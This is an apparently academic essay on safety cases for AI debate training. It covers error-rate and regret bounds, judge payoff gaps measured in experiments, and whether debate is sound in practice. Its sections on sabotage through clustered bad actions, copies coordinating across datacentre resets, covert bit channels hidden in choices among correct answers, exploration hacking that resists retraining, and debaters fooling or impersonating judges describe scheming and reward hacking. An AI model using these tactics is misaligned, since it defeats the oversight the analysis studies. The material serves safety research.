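A deployment involves many answers, so an average error rate is more informative about a deployment than about any one question. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses it in this way, through four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
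2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift past a slightly higher level, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires evidence against exploration hacking. The second requires both a theorem about the debate protocol and judges without large systematic errors. For the third, the developers keep training the agent during deployment. They subject every answer and action to debate and update the agent at regular intervals, so that it adapts when the questions change.

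The fourth claim depends on the setting. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing research that would take humans one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A checker, a version of the model trained to assess papers, debates the paper several times. The developers use it only if it passes every debate.

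### Counting the bad actions

Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. To sabotage research, for example, the agent might have to fake some data, set up a misleading experiment, hide a bug in the analysis and make false statements that go undetected in the checker's debates. The fourth claim holds if the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

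They leave the calculation to future developers, but invented figures show how it would go. Let a run consist of n = 1,000 actions, with ε = 0.1% and Z = 10. The expected number of bad actions is nε = 1. Markov's inequality then gives

$$\Pr[\text{at least } Z \text{ bad actions}]\;\le\;\frac{n\varepsilon}{Z}=\frac{1}{10}.$$

If each action were bad with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more bad actions would be about 1 in 10 million. The two results differ by a factor of about a million, although the error rate is the same.

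An agent that takes ten bad actions in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, reaches the Markov limit. It could do this deliberately or because a blind spot affects every step of certain projects. Even modest clustering removes most of the protection that independence gives. In the next table, bad actions come in groups, the groups occur independently, and the average stays at one bad action per run.

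| Size of each group | Chance of at least 10 bad actions in a run |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 5 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9.5% |

If we assume nothing about how errors cluster, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 in a million per run would require an error rate of 1 in 100 million actions. If one bad action is enough to cause harm, Markov's inequality gives no limit on the risk, and independent errors would cause harm in 63% of runs. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings, where retraining would also come too late. They hope to extend it to these settings by debating candidate actions before the agent carries one out.

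For simplicity, they word the fourth claim as if ε limited the share of bad actions in every run. A run of 1,000 actions could then contain at most one bad action, and sabotage would be impossible. But the debate theorems limit only an average over questions, so some runs can be much worse than others.

### Why assume the worst?

Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it to do as much harm as possible, because nobody has a good way to tell where the human judges fail or what the resulting errors would do. A scheming agent could behave well wherever the judges would notice a problem and act harmfully only where they would not, so the few errors left after training might all be part of one plan.

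This assumption may be too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues themselves think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors, so the remaining errors would be inconsequential. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They consider a system that only predicts how likely statements are to be true, with a guardrail that withholds answers it predicts would be harmful. Such a system could cause serious harm only if it underestimated the danger across many queries in a coordinated way, and they argue that, under the right kind of training, coordinated errors should be very rare.

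The theorem groups possible predictors by training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any one loss level before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction at any level. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous at each level before training, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

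Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but do not derive values for them. Their argument that C is small requires that training never reward a predictor for its answers' effects on the world. They criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback for rewarding effects on the people who evaluate answers. Debate training rewards a system for persuading a judge, so it does not meet their condition, and their conclusion does not automatically apply to the safety case. Their theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

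### Separate runs, one plan

The count of bad actions resets with each run only if runs are isolated. If the agent can continue a plan from one run to the next, the expected number of bad actions over ten runs is ten, which is enough for sabotage in the example. Even if the errors were independent, the total would reach ten or more 54% of the time, though independent errors would not form a plan.

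Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues raise two objections. The agent might interfere with the reset, for instance by hiding information where the next copy will find it. The copies might also coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system, and a reset would not prevent that. If one copy concludes that the best plan is to weaken a particular safety test a little in every paper, the others may reach the same conclusion.

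### Losses over a long deployment

Instead of asking whether a run passes a threshold, one can add up the damage. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, measures a system's regret in total utility over T decisions, with an aligned system as the comparison. Let S be the largest difference in utility that one decision can make, and k the delay, in decisions, before the developers can retrain on new data. With a perfect reward, Christiano's target is a regret of order Sk√T. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that debate leaves behind:

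$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(S\,k\sqrt T\;+\;S\,\varepsilon' T\right).$$

Both sources write ρ for S, which has nothing to do with the stability of an argument.

The first term is the loss from mistakes made while learning. When conditions change, the system makes mistakes that lower its reward until retraining corrects them. The total loss grows only as √T, so the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. For stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, this rate is proven only for convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

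The second term comes from mistakes that the reward does not penalise. More training does not remove them, so every decision can add up to ε′S of expected loss, and the total grows in proportion to T. With k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, and leaving out constant factors, the learning term is 1,000S over the first 10,000 decisions and the term for unpenalised mistakes is 10S. Both terms reach 100,000S after 100 million decisions, and from then on the term for unpenalised mistakes is larger.

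A similar term appears in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a lower bound by Bogunovic and Krause for the case where the learner's reward model can be wrong by up to ε. In their setting, some regret of order εT over T rounds is unavoidable.

A small S does not by itself make a deployment safe. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and points out that this world could still deteriorate if people did not understand the steps.

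### Acceptable claims with a second purpose

The count of bad actions includes only actions that a debate could in principle show to be wrong. Many tasks have several correct answers, and an agent can choose among them for its own reasons. *Unexploitable search*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives the example of an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. None of this advice counts as a bad action, so the count never reaches Z.

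A system can send information through its choice among correct answers. Suppose a search problem requires it to name any marked entry in a long list, and both halves contain marked entries. The system can send one bit with each answer by choosing from the first half or the second. Over a thousand answers, it can send a thousand bits while γ remains zero.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that something similar can happen in doubly-efficient debate. In the paper's example, a debater arguing about whether a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can win with accurate evidence and still choose evidence that points to neglected maintenance.

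In their mathematical model, debater A states a probability for each step of a computation, as it does when human judgments vary. A makes an honest estimate for each step, then adds a small bias b if the hidden hypothesis is true or subtracts b if it is false. The opponent, B, makes its own estimate and objects if it differs from A's stated probability by 1/(300K) or more, where K measures how strongly errors in single steps affect the final answer.

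Whether A can still win despite the bias depends on the bias's size. For K = 1, a bias below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, changes A's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. A bias 10% larger than B's threshold of 1/300 reduces that chance to at most about 1%, because B almost always objects at the first step.

The information about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to b²N, where N is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the original uncertainty. For example, suppose every step has an honest probability of 50%. Over a million steps, a bias of b = 1/2,400 shifts the expected number of yes answers up or down by 417, while chance produces a standard deviation of 500. Someone who knew the honest probabilities could guess the hidden hypothesis correctly about 80% of the time, or 95% with four million steps. The shift grows with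 bN and the standard deviation with √N, and the information depends on the square of their ratio, which is proportional to b²N.

The theorem assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, since nearly certain steps leave little room for bias. It also assumes that the hidden hypothesis is uncertain at the start and that B plays honestly. Holland and colleagues measure the information in the record of the debate, whether or not the judge notices it, and no human reader would notice a bias of 0.04 percentage points. The theorem therefore proves that honest verdicts do not close this channel, but it does not show that a debater could use the channel to change a person's mind. Choosing evidence about the bridge might do that much more easily, but the theorem does not model persuasion.

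Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting B also challenge the total deviation over the last W steps. A then has at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning if it has a constant bias of 1/(150K√W) or more, while an unbiased A defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching a bias of 1/2,400 with K = 1 takes a window of 256 steps. The judge would need about 11 billion human answers to settle one such challenge, compared with 20 million for a dispute about a single step. A could also reverse its bias at every other step, so that the deviations would cancel within the window but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the signal.

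*Unexploitable search* proposes choosing randomly among good answers. In its game, Bob secretly picks a test for bad outputs, and Alice then produces an output. If the test flags it, Bob wins by producing an unflagged output that scores about as well. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, among all high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one close to it with a similar score, at least half of Alice's outputs are then good.

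A commenter objected that Bob could equally well pick tests that flag good outputs, which would push a harmless Alice into producing bad ones half the time. The reply was that bad outputs serving many different aims are hard to combine without losing reward, so the game should at least make it hard for Alice to pursue the same aim across questions. Nobody has shown that this works for players with limited computing power.

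## How loose are the bounds with measured numbers?

Calculating the bound γ ≤ α/Δ requires measuring the payoff gap Δ, which depends on the judge, and the training gap α, which depends on the trained system. Experiments with AI judges imply payoff gaps from below zero to about 0.5, depending largely on how well the judge understands the subject. The training gap is harder to measure because an experiment can show that a system is forgoing payoff, but can't show that it is getting all the payoff available.

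### From judge accuracy to a payoff gap

Suppose two debaters defend different answers, exactly one of which is correct, and the judge picks the correct one with probability a. A debater wins with probability a when it is right and 1 − a when it is wrong, so the average payoff gap is

$$\Delta=2a-1.$$

A judge who is right 75% of the time gives a gap of 0.5, and one who guesses gives no gap at all.

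When the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, accuracy alone does not determine Δ. If 80% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts everything, it is right 80% of the time, but c and s are both 1, so Δ is zero. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) warn in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that a judge who hears only one side may become more likely to agree with it, and that raw accuracy can hide this. They score correct and incorrect verdicts separately.

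The debate studies of 2024 mostly tested judges who lacked information, not ability. In the usual design, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters can read and quote from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped such judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training the debaters helped too. But Buhl and colleagues note that the benefits had not carried over to judges with nearly as much information as the debaters, which is the case that matters for supervising a more capable system. Kenton and others tested such judges in 2024.

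Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on 620 expert-level questions for which exactly one of two strong models had the right answer. The models debated for five turns in front of a much weaker judge. Averaged over twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets, the judges were right 49.2% of the time. Assuming they always chose one of the two answers, the average gap was −0.02, ranging from −0.35 in the worst combination to 0.38 in the best. A judge who always trusted the stronger model would have been right 64.6% of the time.

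Jiang and colleagues propose letting the models change their answers and look for the point their disagreement depends on. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%, but that figure can't be converted into a payoff gap, because neither model loses when the other wins. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. If training rewarded the models when the judge accepted their answer, they could earn almost the full reward by agreeing on any answer. The experiment used untrained models and assumed that they were honest.

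In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), competitive debate was worse at finding errors than a single model. On four of six pairs of models, it lowered a combined score for precision and recall by 14 to 45 points. The paper also proves that a competitive debate can settle into an equilibrium in which the messages contain no information about the answer. The proof assumes that messages don't directly affect the debaters' payoffs and that the judge checks no leaf question. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems about recursive debate, but it does apply to the simpler debates that most experiments use.

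### Accepted and rejected answers

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report enough about a prover and a verifier to calculate c and s. The prover defends an answer to a multiple-choice question, and the verifier challenges it before accepting or rejecting. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never revised it. Let p be the share of all answers that are correct, r the share accepted, and π the share of accepted answers that are correct. Then

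$$c=\frac{r\,\pi}{p},\qquad s=\frac{r\,(1-\pi)}{1-p}.$$

The table applies these formulas to results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects. The last column assumes a training gap of 0.02.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | c | s | Δ | Bound on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 4.1% |
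| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.09 | None |

With the same two models, the accuracy gap between accepted answers and the rest is useful on one set of questions and negative on the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate.

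These gaps are probably too favourable. The prover was defending its best guess, so s here covers honest mistakes, whereas soundness concerns the most convincing wrong answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky and colleagues, identifies a measurable condition for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who has heard only the opening argument, because otherwise the critic has little to add.

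Some published judge accuracies do not measure oversight. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small models as judges, and the best agreed with the answer key in 89.55% of 64,824 judgments. But every judge could see a reference answer, which a debate judge does not have. The study is more useful as evidence about shared mistakes. If the best judges made independent errors, a majority of three would be right about 97% of the time, but majority voting improved on the best judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

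### People who defer to the model

Another difficulty is that human judges may answer a question themselves when they know the answer and defer to the model when they do not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method, and they suggest that many participants did this.

A judge like this can have a large average gap and still offer little protection. If people know the answer to 60% of questions and accept whatever the model says on the rest, they accept every correct answer and reject 60% of wrong answers spread randomly across the questions, so the average gap Δ is 0.6. But a perfectly trained system could still get all of the other 40% wrong.

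In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Confidence can't be converted into Δ, but this result suggests that giving judges more time to check will not always widen the gap.

### How training changes the judge's accuracy

A payoff gap measured before training may no longer hold afterwards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge was a weaker model that was not itself trained. Training did not use the answer key, so the researchers could measure accuracy against it.

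Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early experiments without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length. A judge who nearly always sides with Bob accepts few answers, correct or incorrect, so c and s are both close to zero and the gap between them almost disappears. Limiting Bob to 150 words prevented this, though it left him less room to explain subtle errors.

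Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for uninformative ones. If p is the share of answers that are correct and r the share that the judge accepts, it converts to a payoff gap as

$$\Delta=\text{MCC}\,\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

For example, a judge with an MCC of 0.5 who accepts 80% of answers when 75% are correct has an average gap of 0.46.

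*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the answers became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the model had nearly mastered the task when this experiment began. Either way, trainers need to keep remeasuring Δ during training, as they do judge error.

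### What a flat reward curve can hide

A reward curve can stop rising even when α is not small, because two debaters who improve at the same rate will keep winning equally often. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by pitting debaters from slightly different stages of training against each other. Bob showed clear progress for about the first 25% of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, later versions did not consistently beat earlier ones. This suggests that learning had stopped, but the comparison included only strategies that training had already found, so a better one could still exist.

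Exploration hacking would keep it from being found. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. Rad and colleagues analysed a method that compares several answers to the same question. A model trained this way learns nothing if the answers are all identical. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that exploit this.

They taught a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task imported a software package used for safety tests. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the package and only about 20% with it. The researchers then rewarded it for passing the tests. It did not improve on the triggered tasks, although it still did well on the others. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the model was forgoing about 0.45 on every triggered task. With Δ = 0.5, a training gap that large would allow wrong answers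 to 90% of questions.

The choice of strategy mattered more than how reliably the model followed it. On multiple-choice biology questions, one model aimed for wrong answers 95% of the time. Its occasional correct answers earned rewards, and training raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another model always tried to pick the shortest option and managed this only 80% of the time, yet its accuracy did not improve.

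A rising curve is not reassuring either. Jang and colleagues point out that a model could improve for a while and then stop well below its best, or earn a high reward while avoiding the particular behaviour its developers wanted.

About 100 steps of training on correct solutions from a smaller model restored the coding ability that reinforcement learning had failed to recover. The researchers kept only the solutions that performed well. In debate training, nobody can select good answers to the hardest questions this way, so trainers would have to use easier questions and hope the improvement carries over to the hardest ones.

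The experiments show that a model can resist training if someone has taught it how. They are weaker evidence that models will do so on their own. Jang and colleagues found that some frontier models reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they know enough about their training. The main thing these models seemed to lack was the tendency to act on such plans. AI monitors could also distinguish the models taught to resist from models that were simply less capable.

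### Exploration hacking in debate

Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied exploration hacking in a one-round debate whose payoff gap, Δ, they could set. They trained a critic to defer to false answers about health, then tried to undo this with reinforcement learning. The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict. If it accepted a lie about health, the judge gave it 0 with probability k and 1 otherwise. Deferring earned 1 − k on average, so Δ was k.

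On these lies, the critic's training gap is Δ times the share it misses. With a perfect judge, the critic was catching 74% of them near the end of training and still improving, so its gap was 0.26 per lie. A critic without the earlier training in deference caught about 90%. The difference between the two critics grew as the judge became weaker. A weak judge also makes the training gap small even when the critic is bad. Before reinforcement learning, the critic caught only 8% of lies, but with k = 0.1 its gap would be just 0.092 per lie.

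In a second experiment, two copies of a larger model that had been trained to answer wrongly debated general-knowledge questions. They were instructed to keep answering wrongly on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training data. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health questions than on the others, and longer debates slowed the recovery on health questions further. If accuracy on health questions were still 40 points too low and each wrong answer carried a penalty of one unit, the average training gap would be only 0.056 (0.14 × 0.40).

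Judges usually penalised the debaters when they tried to answer badly, so the debaters did not achieve this through clever deception. But the instruction to answer health questions wrongly stopped what they learned on other subjects from carrying over to health. When health questions made up half of the training data, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and on other subjects. A training gap can therefore persist in one subject even when the model's attempts to resist training fail.

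### Training against a frozen debater

Buhl and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which the trainers stop updating Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's payoff hardly falls, this is some evidence that the debaters were not holding back.

In a zero-sum game, Bob gains whatever Alice loses, so if extra training for Bob lowers her average payoff by 0.03, his training gap was at least 0.03 when the test began. If her payoff doesn't change, his gap may be zero, or the extra training may have missed the same strategies as the original training. Starting with a different model as Bob would make the second explanation less likely but could not rule it out.

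In the prover-estimator theorem, Alice moves first, and each of her strategies is valued at the payoff it would earn after Bob has adapted to it. To measure her gap, the trainers would have to train a new Bob for every alternative Alice they try. Freezing Bob and training Alice does not measure this gap, because she might gain 0.05 by exploiting a weakness in the frozen Bob, then lose it all once he resumes learning.

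Sampling can estimate the gap with less compute. The trainers can have a debater write 100 arguments for each question and submit the one that scores best. The average improvement is a lower limit on the debater's gap, but the judge must score the winning arguments again, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used this kind of selection instead of training. Optimising the first debater against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both. Either the critic had little left to gain, or the search was too weak to find the improvement.

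Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that fixed critics did no better than no critic in reinforcement learning, so they concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. They also trained Bob on solutions from a frozen Alice, using the answer key to set his reward. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Bob's ability to spot errors is therefore a poor measure of how much payoff he could gain from it.

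None of these experiments freezes a debater at the end of debate training and trains a fresh opponent against it for the same payoff.

### How many debates would confirm the payoff?

Even when α is not in question, measuring an average payoff precisely enough can be impractical. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and a target of 5% wrong answers, an error of 2.4 in a million in the prover's measured payoff shifts the prover-estimator theorem's bound on wrong answers by one percentage point.

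Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of debates needed. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the average of N independent debates is within t of the true value with 95% confidence once

$$N\ge\frac{2^2\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

For t = 2.44 × 10⁻⁶, this is about 1.2 trillion debates. If each debate needs one human answer, a thousand people each answering one question per second without a break would take 39 years.

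Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable payoffs possible. If the standard deviation σ is known to be smaller, Bernstein's inequality needs fewer debates:

$$N\ge\frac{\left(2\sigma^2+\tfrac43 t\right)\ln 40}{t^2}.$$

| Standard deviation of payoff | ρ = 4, d = 5 (within 2.4 in a million) | ρ = 2, d = 3 (within 625 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 trillion | 19 million |
| 0.1 | 12 billion | 200,000 |
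| 0.01 | 130 million | 9,800 |

A standard deviation of 0.01 is possible if, for instance, one debate in 10,000 wins or loses a whole unit and the rest hardly vary. However small the variance, this formula requires at least about 2 million debates for the longer protocol, because a smaller sample could miss rare large payoffs.

Trainers can remove some of the variance by using the estimator's probabilities to calculate the average result of every random draw between rounds, instead of drawing. The remaining variance comes from the bet on the leaf question, which has the largest stake. If the estimator correctly gives a leaf a 90% chance of being true and the prover always bets, the standard deviation is still 0.3, and the measurement takes about 110 billion debates. A well-trained prover might stop making bets that gain nothing on average, but the payoff doesn't reward it for stopping.

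### Where the bounds are loose

For the simple ratio, two sources of slack multiply together. Let D be the average payoff that a wrong answer actually costs. The bound exceeds the true rate of wrong answers by a factor of

$$\frac{\alpha/\Delta}{\gamma}=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma D}\times\frac{D}{\Delta}.$$

The factor α/(γD) is the slack from Markov's inequality, which attributes all the forgone payoff to wrong answers. Suppose a system answers 1% of questions wrongly, loses an average payoff of 0.4 per error, and has a training gap of 0.02. Wrong answers then account for 0.004 of the gap and weak arguments for correct answers account for the other 0.016, so the bound is five times too high. Trainers could reduce this slack by using questions with an answer key to measure how much payoff the system loses when it answers correctly. The worst-case bound for a whole deployment also comes from Markov's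 inequality, and it assumes that every error falls in the same few runs. Evidence about how errors cluster would tighten it.

D/Δ is the slack from using the smallest gap for every question. If the gap is only 0.1 for some wrong answers in the same example, the bound is another four times too high, or 20% for a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Measuring the gap separately for each subject helps, but it can also show that a bound based on the average gap was too low. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the overall gap of 0.28 combines 0.45 in mathematics, 0.18 in biology and medicine, and −0.23 in engineering. If every question within a subject had the same gap, a system could get all the engineering questions wrong, 4.9% of the total, without lowering its score. A training gap of 0.02 would then allow errors on another 11% of questions, in biology and medicine. The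 bound is therefore about 16%, compared with 7% using the overall gap, though the engineering figure is based on only 25 questions.

Union bounds cause less slack. They add up the chances of separate failures as if the failures never coincided. In the prover-estimator theorem's limit of 5ε, 2ε covers questions where provability or stability fails. If both always failed on the same questions, ε would cover them.

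The cost that the proof assigns to each of those failures, a whole unit of payoff, matters far more. But a prover that can tell in advance that its argument will fail can decline every bet and still earn at least zero. If f is the share of questions on which it foresees a failure, and neither premise fails on the others, its average payoff is at least (1 − f)/ρ^(d+1). The rest of the proof then gives

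$$\gamma\le f+\rho^{\,d+1}(\eta+2\alpha).$$

The failure rate now enters the bound directly instead of being multiplied by 4,096. For a 5% target, each premise could fail on 1 question in 100 instead of 2.4 in a million. But failures may be hard to foresee, because an unstable step can come several rounds into the debate, after the prover has placed bets it expected to win back later. The requirement on the training gap also stays the same.

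The factor that grows exponentially with depth is the hardest to remove. With one human answer per debate, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the lower bound by Li and colleagues limits the payoff gap to 1/1,024. Their protocol reaches that limit, so no improvement to prover-estimator debate could gain more than a factor of eight under the same assumptions.

Trainers can still choose questions with sturdier arguments. If the rules allow a stability of 4 in the first round but require 2 in the other four rounds, the factor is 4 × 2⁴ = 64 instead of 1,024.

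Experiments have not tested this dependence on depth, because most of their debates add rounds of argument without splitting the claim. These extra rounds can help. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, its verdicts stayed more reliable if Alice could reply to Bob's criticism. Gould and colleagues also found that longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. Brown and colleagues saw slower recovery in longer debates, which worsens α, but the theorems' formula for depth does not include this effect.

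### An experiment that would test the bound

No published experiment seems to have measured α, Δ and γ together in a way that could test the inequality. The one by Kenton and colleagues comes closest. At peak accuracy, the debate-trained model was wrong on 25.3% of new problems, compared with 27.4% for the model trained without Bob. A model trained directly on the answer key was wrong on 22.7%, so training could have produced a more accurate Alice. If her solutions earned the same average rewards for right and wrong answers as before, and Δ were 0.46, the debate-trained Alice would be forgoing at least 0.026 × 0.46 = 0.012 in average reward. But dividing this by Δ just gives back the 2.6 points of accuracy used to calculate it.

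The deference experiment by Brown and colleagues has the same limitation. Its reward rule makes α equal to Δ times the share of lies missed, so the numbers could not have violated the bound. A real test needs an estimate of α that does not come from γ.

A small artificial task would make this possible. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, agents choose which cells of an image the judge sees, the judges play almost as well as their capacity allows, and the researchers can adjust how hard the agents optimise. With a small enough set of images and moves, a computer could calculate the best possible payoff on every question. The researchers could then do the following:

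1. Add judge errors at a known rate, some random and some repeated every time the same question comes up.
2. Find the most successful argument for every wrong answer, and use the payoffs to calculate Δ for each question.
3. Stop training at several points, calculate α from the best possible payoffs, and count the wrong answers.
4. Repeat the experiment with recursive debates of different depths, and with debaters taught to avoid certain strategies.

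A result above α/Δ would mean that one of the premises was false, for example because some wrong answers lower the payoff by less than Δ. If the result were below α/Δ, the gap would be the slack in the bound. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, measuring an average to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million debates by Hoeffding's inequality, which is manageable when a program acts as the judge.

Published rates of cheating by deployed AI agents measure something like γ on the tasks the testers chose. They are not a test of these theorems, because the agents did not reach a known approximate equilibrium of a debate or prover-verifier game.
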